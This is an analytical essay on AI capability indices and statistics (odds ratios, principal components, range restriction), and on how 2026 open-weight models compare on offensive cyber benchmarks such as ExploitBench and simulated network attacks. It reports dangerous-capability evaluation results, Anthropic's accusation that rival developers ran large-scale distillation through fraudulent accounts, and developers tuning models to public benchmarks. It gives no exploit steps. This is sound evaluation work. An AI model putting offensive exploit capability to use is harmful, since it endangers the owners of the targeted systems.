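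In a weighted average, a saturated test adds nearly the same number of points to every leading model, which narrows the gaps between their totals. Benchmark maintainers remove such tests for this reason. Terminal-Bench's maintainers drop a task once every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Because of saturation, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, which tests instruction following, in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. Epoch keeps old benchmarks to help it compare models across several years, but it scores a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%.

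### A fourteenfold gap and a fivefold gap

CAISI's index puts GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so this lead implies that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1). On the cyber test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% (odds of about 2.4 to 1) and DeepSeek scored 32% (about 0.47 to 1), so GPT-5.5's odds were only about five times DeepSeek's.

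The factor of 14 applies to the odds on each task, while the factor of five comes from averages over a whole benchmark. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty shrinks the ratio, so these factors don't show that the cyber gap is smaller than the overall gap.

Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the weaker of two models solves 60% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones. Its average is 32%, the same as DeepSeek's on the cyber test. A model with 14 times the odds of solving each task would solve about 95% of the easy tasks and 37% of the hard ones, for an average of 66%. That average corresponds to odds of about 1.9 to 1, compared with 0.47 to 1 for the weaker model, so the averages make a fourteenfold advantage look only about fourfold.

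The same thing happens throughout CAISI's table. GPT-5.5's odds, calculated from its averages, are about 4.5 times DeepSeek's on PortBench, 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2 and 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified, all far below 14. OTIS-AIME-2025 is the only test without a usable ratio, because a perfect score has infinite odds.

The 460-point figure also combines all five fields, so it can't show whether the lead in cyber is larger or smaller than the overall lead. Answering that requires fitting the individual cyber tasks separately and comparing the result with the fit for all fields.

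### Two months behind or eight

The choice of tests can also change how far behind a model seems to be. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI's suite put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. However, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek itself said the model fell short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

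CAISI illustrated the difference with two charts, one showing the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and the other showing tests from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lagged. The second chart leaves out the tests on which DeepSeek did well, so it makes the contrast look starker than the full table does. The eight-month estimate, however, comes from the whole suite.

The best-known technical objection came from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter that follows open models. They argue that three benchmarks explain the huge difference in points, and they see a problem with each:

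- CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used IRT to estimate the rest of the score.
- PortBench is private to CAISI.
- CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

The published scores support their explanation of the gap. Without those three tests, the equally weighted average of the remaining three fields is 84% for DeepSeek and 89% for GPT-5.5. The gap falls from 20 points to 5, and Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by less than one point.

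CAISI had reasons to include PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2. Both are among the tests with the most room for models to differ, while most of the others are close to saturation. CAISI also describes both as held-out tests, so developers are unlikely to have trained on the questions. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, and that public benchmarks may therefore understate how far these models trail. Private tests guard against this, but outsiders can't check the questions.

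The estimated cyber score is a more serious weakness for anyone interested in dangerous capability, because it is the only cyber result CAISI gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro and is partly based on a statistical prediction. But removing the cyber test and weighting the other four fields equally doesn't change the overall order. Opus 4.6 still leads DeepSeek by 77% to 71%.

Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI ran the tests. It gave every model the same basic tools and a fixed token budget so that the results would be comparable. But programmers use models inside products such as Claude Code, which supply better tools and which some models are trained with. They cite the conversion of Bun, a large software project, from one programming language to another as a task that would look impossible in a simple test set-up. Better tools would probably raise every model's score, so this objection affects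 the gap only if those tools help DeepSeek more than its rivals. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks the best open models are closer to closed models than Lambert does.

CAISI's chart showed American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones, but other indices showed steadier gaps. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the gap had stayed fairly constant on Artificial Analysis' index, and suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". Brand and Lambert pointed out that on Epoch's index, open models had stayed roughly three to seven months behind closed ones since DeepSeek's R1 model. Part of the difference may come from the choice of groups, because CAISI compared countries and Brand and Lambert compared open models with closed ones.

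CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results, which is a good safeguard against running many tests and keeping the convenient ones. It also reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, to check that it was running the model properly. Neither step settles whether the suite had the right mix of tests, or why abstract puzzles should count as much as cyber attack. No neutral set of weights exists, because the right weights depend on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about attacks on computer networks, for example, has little reason to give mathematics competitions a fifth of the total.

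### Separate indices for separate fields

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. One remedy is to publish a separate score for each field, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does for mathematics, software engineering and cyber.

Epoch calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. For each field, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from its general index fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only the model's results in that field. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the field to get a score. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well on the other benchmarks.

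This method wouldn't work for cyber, because Epoch's general index has almost no cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, ranging from chess puzzles and creative writing to graduate-level science. Only Cybench and ExploitBench are specifically about cyber attack, although a few others, including Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizons, contain some security tasks. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. These criteria don't particularly favor hacking tests, which may be why the index has so few.

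To build the cyber index, Epoch added 34 cyber benchmarks and re-estimated all the benchmark difficulties and slopes. It then held those fixed and calculated each model's capability from the cyber results alone. A model can therefore have a cyber score without a general one, as an early version of Mythos Preview does. The general scores Epoch displays beside the cyber scores still come from the original index, so a model specialized in hacking would have a high cyber score but might have an ordinary general one.

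These indices suit comparisons between models, but they can't show whether one field has advanced faster than another over several years. The general index sets a benchmark's difficulty at the general capability where models score 50%. Suppose models had improved at mathematics twice as fast as at everything else. A model that passed a much harder mathematics test would then have only slightly more general capability than one that passed an easy test, so the fit would place the two tests close together on the scale. A mathematics index that used those difficulties would rise at the same pace as the general index and hide the faster progress in mathematics.

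Epoch warns that its method scales every field to the general pace in this way. The results would still show a sudden jump by one model, or a company's models going from below average to above average in a field. But if the lines for cyber and general capability rise together for three years, that isn't evidence that models have improved at hacking as fast as at everything else.

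## How far one general ability explains all the scores

Models that do well at mathematics tend to do well at coding and reasoning too, which limits how much separate scores for each field can add. Epoch AI measured this across 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as a second mathematics test would be.

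Epoch's overall index correlates even more strongly with the individual benchmarks, at a median of 0.90, though the figure for one benchmark was only 0.46. The median overstates the agreement because the benchmarks are among the index's inputs.

### One large component

Principal component analysis is a way to estimate how many separate abilities the scores reflect. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would capture much. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so models that do well across the benchmarks score high on this component.

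Analyses from 2026 found a higher share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to Artificial Analysis' scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot from the same company, and the first component explained 79% of the variation across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The pattern is weaker in humans, with the first component typically explaining 40–60% of the variation between people on cognitive tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

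In a harder test, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted the models' scores on it from their average on the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average explained 77% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.88). Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was too consistent to be chance under the statistical method that predicted best, but under two other methods the three factors predicted worse than the average. A second or third ability may therefore help to predict these scores, but the average alone predicts them almost as well.

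### Hazardous knowledge

Those benchmarks contain little about weapons or hacking. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) directly examined the link between general ability and dangerous skills. They suspected that many "safety" benchmarks measure general ability, so they computed a general capability score for 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with each model's results on safety tests. One of these tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measures knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security.

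General capability predicted hazardous knowledge very well, with correlations of 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these as negative because they treat a lower score on hazardous knowledge as safer. For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The amount of computation used to train a model predicted hazardous knowledge equally well, with a correlation of 0.91 in biology.

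Preference ratings tracked general capability less closely than composite indexes did. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between general capability and the Arena rating. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that its own capability scale correlated at 0.70 with Arena's ranking across 69 models, and at 0.93 with Epoch's composite index. A composite index is therefore a better basis than a preference rating for guessing at dangerous knowledge from a public leaderboard.

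The 2024 result has two weaknesses as evidence about today's leaders. WMDP tests a model's knowledge, but carrying out a 32-step network attack takes more than knowledge. The 26 models also ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. A model that much larger will have more knowledge of viruses and of nearly everything else.

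### "Claudiness" and two possible worlds

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was much smaller than the first, and only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch's author first read it as skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who saw the list said it described Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

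These models were from 2024 and 2025, so the component can't be used to judge what Claude is bad at now. It does suggest that two developers can reach similar overall scores with different mixes of skills, which Ho and colleagues had also suspected from the errors of their one-number model.

Epoch uses the finding to distinguish two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. A developer can raise only that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and each takes its own work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

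AI systems can have narrow or general abilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

If one general ability explains the scores, the model with the highest overall score is probably also the best at hacking, even if its developer never trained it to hack. If each skill depends on specific training, which model is best at hacking depends on which developer paid for that training, and a company could top the index with a model that is mediocre at hacking. The correlations between test scores would look much the same in both cases, because a developer with more money and computing power would improve on every test.

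Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer distinguishes this well-established statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. The same pattern can arise if each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use.

Epoch's analysis treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. A better test would be to check whether scores still follow general capability on a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. But outsiders can't tell which skills those are, because they don't know what developers trained on. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly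 also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

### Why the correlation shrinks among the leaders

Even in a deep world, a correlation of 0.68 across all models would exaggerate how well an overall score ranks the best few, as Epoch AI itself warns. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. GPT-2 XL would score below Opus 4.5 on almost any test. Pairs like that raise the correlation but don't help compare Opus 4.5 with rivals released the same month.

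Release date alone accounts for much of the general component. *The Price of Intelligence* found a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. When Zhu subtracted the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was small enough that the true fall could have been zero, and part of what Zhu subtracted was real progress. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in open models' scores was largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

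Statisticians call the underlying problem range restriction. Height is a good predictor of basketball skill in the general population but a poor one among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose that overall scores and scores in one field are both measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and that

field score = *r* × overall score + a random part

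where *r* is the correlation across all models. The random part has variance 1 − *r*², and the overall score contributes the remaining *r*². Now keep only the top models, and let *u* be the spread of their overall scores as a fraction of the spread among all models. The contribution from the overall score shrinks to *r*²*u*², while the random part stays as large as before. The correlation among the top models is then

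*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the top models have a third of the spread of the full set, the correlation falls from *r* = 0.68 to *r*′ ≈ 0.30. The one-third figure is an illustrative assumption. The true figure depends on which models count as top and which are included in the full set.

This correlation can be turned into a chance of picking the right leader. Take two top models that are one standard deviation apart overall, measured among top models, and assume that scores follow normal distributions. The higher-ranked model's expected lead in the field is *r*′ standard deviations. Both models have a random part, so the difference between them varies around that lead with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*′²)). The chance that the higher-ranked model also leads in the field is

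Φ(*r*′ / √(2(1 − *r*′²))) ≈ Φ(0.22) ≈ 59%

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Using 0.68 without the correction would give 74%. That higher figure is correct for two models that are a full standard deviation apart among *all* models, which is three times as large a gap.

The result depends on both inputs:

| Correlation across all models | Spread of the top models | Correlation among the top models | Chance that the overall leader leads in the field |
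|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Uncorrected | 0.68 | 74% |
| 0.68 | One half | 0.42 | 63% |
| 0.68 | One third | 0.30 | 59% |
| 0.68 | One fifth | 0.18 | 55% |
| 0.86 (hazardous cyber knowledge in 2024) | One third | 0.49 | 65% |
| 0.88 (Zhu's hidden benchmarks) | One third | 0.53 | 67% |

A correlation of 0.68 is arguably too low for composite indices. It comes from comparing individual benchmarks, and an index averages out some of their noise. Some of the random variation is also measurement error, so models' real skills may agree better than their scores do. But even at 0.88, the overall leader would trail in the field about one time in three. Larger gaps are more informative. If the correlation is 0.68 and top models have a third of the full spread, a lead of two standard deviations among those models raises the overall leader's chance of also leading in the field from 59% to 67%.

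Real benchmark data show the same loss of agreement. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), Perlitz, Gera and colleagues analysed more than 40 benchmarks with results up to January 2024. Pairs of benchmarks agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models picked at random, and almost never agreed on the top three.

Narrowing the range of model sizes can even reverse a correlation. Across models of widely differing sizes, *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of about +0.5 between scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.68, so models that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at the stories. The negative correlation was weaker, at −0.30, among 50 larger models, so the reversal may not extend to the frontier.

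Evidence from leading models gives more support to a general ability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 frontier models from 10 developers on SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72, even though the developers had trained their models in different ways. But many of the models were far apart in ability, with those released since the start of 2025 scoring from 42% to 81% on the software test. The correlation among the best three or four models at any one time could be much lower.

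Krakauer finds signs that the general component has weakened since models began to reason at length before answering. On four older benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on. But the later group has only four models, and several of the tests were close to saturation by then, which alone would lower the share. Zhu's figure of 79% for July 2026 is better evidence because it comes from harder tests and many more models, and it gives little sign that the general component has collapsed.

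### What could make developers' profiles differ

A developer's choice of training tasks is the most direct cause of an uneven profile. Companies now train models in reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks where the model learns from its successes. Epoch AI observes that developers invest heavily in such environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if skill transferred freely between fields, though Epoch AI grants that specialised training could still transfer very well.

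*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* reports a correlation between coding and science scores of above 0.87 among models from a single developer, compared with 0.72 when all developers are pooled. The difference hints that each company strikes its own balance between the two skills, but it could also arise because a company's successive models usually improve at both. Even if companies do strike different balances, the pooled correlation of 0.72 means that models with higher coding scores still tend to have higher science scores.

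Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, could also produce an uneven profile, because the weaker model learns most about the subjects its developer asked about. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had targeted coding, tool use, computer use, vision and agentic reasoning. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges focused on reasoning and grading answers.

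Hacking is missing from those lists, and a developer would have had trouble copying it because Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on cyber tests. It argues that the government results support this explanation, since the evaluators had to switch off the American models' safeguards to reveal skills that a developer could not have copied through distillation.

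That is a plausible guess, but the test results can't confirm it. Nobody has published an analysis that traces Kimi K3's cyber results to its training data, and a shortage of computing power could have produced the same gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Models other than Claude may also have been distilled, since Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar extraction attempts the same month. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* adds that Chinese developers have strong researchers and pre-trained models of their own, so distillation can't account for everything their models do well or badly.

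Developers can also tune a model to public benchmarks, which raises its overall score more than its real ability. *How far behind are open models* looked for this effect by comparing how far open models lagged on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It measured the lag as the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score level. The lag was about four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Singh and colleagues had shown the effect of such tuning on a small scale in their training experiment with Arena data.

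The difference between public and private tests has other possible causes. To keep the questions secret, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese open-weight models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. All three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private, so the subject may matter as well as the secrecy. Some private tests also had leaks that favoured closed models. OpenAI, for instance, had access to FrontierMath problems.

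Tuning doesn't seem to have made public scores worthless. The lag followed the same trend over time on both sets of benchmarks. Zhu cites a related analysis in which removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. However, a ranking of many models of unequal ability would stay stable even if a few leaders changed places. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, reported in April 2026 that open-weight models were very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many obscure ones. Developers are unlikely to have tuned their models for all of those obscure tests.

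## Open-weight models that ranked high overall and were tested on cyber attack

In the summer of 2026, Chinese developers released three open-weight models that ranked near the top overall, and outside evaluators soon tested each on cyber attack. Kimi K3 was much further behind the leaders in cyber attack than its overall score suggested, while GLM-5.2 was, if anything, slightly closer than its score suggested. Verdicts on GLM-5.3 seemed to conflict, mostly because people compared it with different American models.

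### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

Kimi K3 came third on the July Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis called it comparable to two older American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, and second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which is built from long business projects. It can evidently sustain long tasks and use tools, which a network attack also requires.

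The joint test by UK AISI and CAISI relied heavily on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit turns a software flaw into something an attacker can use. ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It must build the most powerful exploit it can. Progress is measured by 16 milestones, called flags, which range from causing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. A model's score is the share of flags it captures, so it can score well above zero without completing an exploit.

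Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags, while the leading American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2%. The gap was wider for arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which the American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 achieved on none.

The index was a fair guide to how Kimi K3 compared with models that had similar overall scores. CAISI had recently measured GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 at 38%, so Kimi K3 was only six to nine points below them. But the index understated how far ahead the leading models were. GPT-5.6 Sol led Kimi K3 by only two index points, yet *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's results page for its next model, lists its ExploitBench score as 76.5%. OpenAI's models had improved greatly at writing exploits between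 GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while their index scores had barely changed.

These ExploitBench scores come from separate rounds of testing, so differences of a few points mean little. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint test, a difference larger than the standard error of about one point that CAISI gives for the first result.

On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had done so before, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 may therefore be able to harm small, weakly defended networks even though it scored zero for arbitrary code execution.

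The samples are small. If a model's true success rate on flaws like these were *p*, it would fail on all 41 with probability

(1 − *p*)^41

which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 7%. Kimi K3's true rate of arbitrary code execution could therefore be a few per cent, but it is very unlikely to be anywhere near the American models' 49%. The range result is much less precise. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

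A larger uncertainty comes from the choice of test. Because of Kimi K3's hosting set-up, the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber evaluations, and they estimated its general cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The other models' estimates used more tasks from more areas of hacking. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider confidence interval, mainly because it is based on fewer tasks. The interval can't show whether Kimi K3 is unusually weak at browser flaws and stronger elsewhere, because CAISI's formula assumes that each model has a single level of cyber ability across all tasks.

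Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gave a more favourable account of the model in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It used three sets of tests: short technical problems called Atomic Tasks, multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench, and an open-ended search for flaws in real targets called FrontierCyber. Kimi K3 solved several of the short problems, including some browser exploitation, and became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests with a verified success on CyScenarioBench. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and closed models first succeeded only in early 2026, so Kimi K3 was months behind them by that measure.

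But a first success shows only that a model has passed a threshold, and the leaders may be far beyond it. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, and Irregular found that the strongest closed models still had a clear advantage on the hardest tests. Irregular and the two institutes therefore agree that Kimi K3 trailed the leaders. They differ mainly in emphasis, as Irregular compared it with earlier open models and the institutes compared it with the best American models.

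### GLM-5.2 and the shorter cyber lag

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, a month before Kimi K3. It scored 51 on the July index, nine points behind the leader, so anyone going by the index would have worried about it less than about Kimi K3. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found that it matched the American models GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber, so judging it by its overall lag would have underestimated its hacking ability.

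A two-month difference is small for this method. CAISI fitted the overall and cyber scales separately, using 15 benchmarks for the overall one, and said only that GLM-5.2 was "similar" to each American model. The cyber match is loose, since GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. The overall lag also depends on the index. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its general index, which is no longer than CAISI's cyber lag for GLM-5.2.

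CAISI's private software test, PortBench, shows how much a model's apparent overall ability depends on the choice of benchmark. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. Anyone who used Z.ai's public coding results as the measure of overall ability would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than at other things, which is the opposite of what CAISI concluded.

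The four-month lag also covered an unusually large advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come out in April, and AISI counts their gains in cyber capability among the largest since it began testing. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 did worse on complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reported that the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, often completing reconnaissance or an early stage but not the rest of the attack. Irregular put its overall cyber capability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but judged it less reliable, and all three did better on the scenarios. The lag of nearly seven months that AISI measured on the cyber ranges fits this pattern. GLM-5.2's lag on self-contained cyber problems was therefore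 probably shorter than its overall lag, but its lag on complete attacks probably was not. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance, so the true lags may be a little shorter.

SecureWorld's *Alert* ran a headline saying GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". The comparison circulating at the time came from the security company Semgrep and covered one kind of flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of about 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored between 32% and 37%. An F1 score combines the share of real flaws that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, so a model that found 39% of the flaws and was right in 39% of its reports would score 39%.

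That result puts GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of a different Anthropic product on one type of flaw, which is far from showing that it matches Mythos. SecureWorld added that Z.ai claimed to match Mythos on other bug-finding benchmarks, but CAISI found that the company hadn't published any cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2. The article was more careful than its headline and described the result as a rival catching up on one task.

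### GLM-5.3 and its rival verdicts

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 60 on that month's Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 also scored 60, up from 57 in July because Artificial Analysis had revised the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63.

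Z.ai's figures show how differently models with nearly the same index score can perform on cyber tests:

| Model | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm them. ExploitBench and the 869-task ExploitGym test whether it can build working exploits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had the same index score, but GLM-5.3 solved nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one index point higher and solved more than twice as many as GLM-5.3. The index never reverses the order of the four models on the exploit tests, but a one-point difference on it can correspond to very different gaps in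 skill.

Most of the excitement about GLM-5.3 came from its CyberGym score. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it had beaten both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark. GLM-5.3 led Anthropic's best score, 83.8%, by 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 once on each task, and a score from a single run has a standard error of about 0.9 points from chance alone, so the lead can't establish which model is better.

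CyberGym also does little to separate these models. GLM-5.2 scored within seven points of the leaders on it, which lends some support to the SecureWorld headline about finding bugs, but it was more than 50 points behind on ExploitBench. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* noted this limit in August, reporting that Anthropic's Mythos 5 remained well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits, 78.0% to 54.4%.

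KrASIA and DeepLearning.AI attributed Anthropic's scores to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's table lists them under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". That label apparently refers to the public version, which passes some requests to a weaker model. The news reports are probably right about the cyber scores, because a version that passed on most cyber requests would be unlikely to have scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%.

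Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploit scores, but some of the improvement could come from different tools. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench inside Claude Code. The scores it lists for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match, to the decimal, those Shen reported from the British and American test, so Z.ai probably copied them.

The ExploitGym results are better evidence of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3, because Z.ai ran both models with the same tools. It set time limits of two and six hours and adjusted for how fast each model produces text, assuming 115 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. A timed test partly rewards speed, but speed explains only part of the difference here. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, enough time to produce about 830,000 tokens, while Kimi K3 solved 70 in six hours, enough time to produce about 860,000.

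GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai calls the cyber skill "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected. Axios reported that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's account is consistent with both, as it says that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws and that the model then improved at exploiting them more than the company had intended. This is some evidence for both of Epoch AI's proposed explanations for correlated scores. Training aimed at particular skills raised cyber ability far more than it raised the index, as one would expect if each skill takes separate work. However, skill at finding flaws also seems to have carried over to exploiting them, which Z.ai hadn't been training for.

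On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. The researchers tested the models on 100 tasks picked at random from an internal benchmark of exploits against compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

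Percentages this low are hard to compare. If each model tried each task once, one succeeded four times and the other six, a difference that could easily be luck. Even four successes against none would then be weak evidence of a real difference. But a larger count gave a similar result. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

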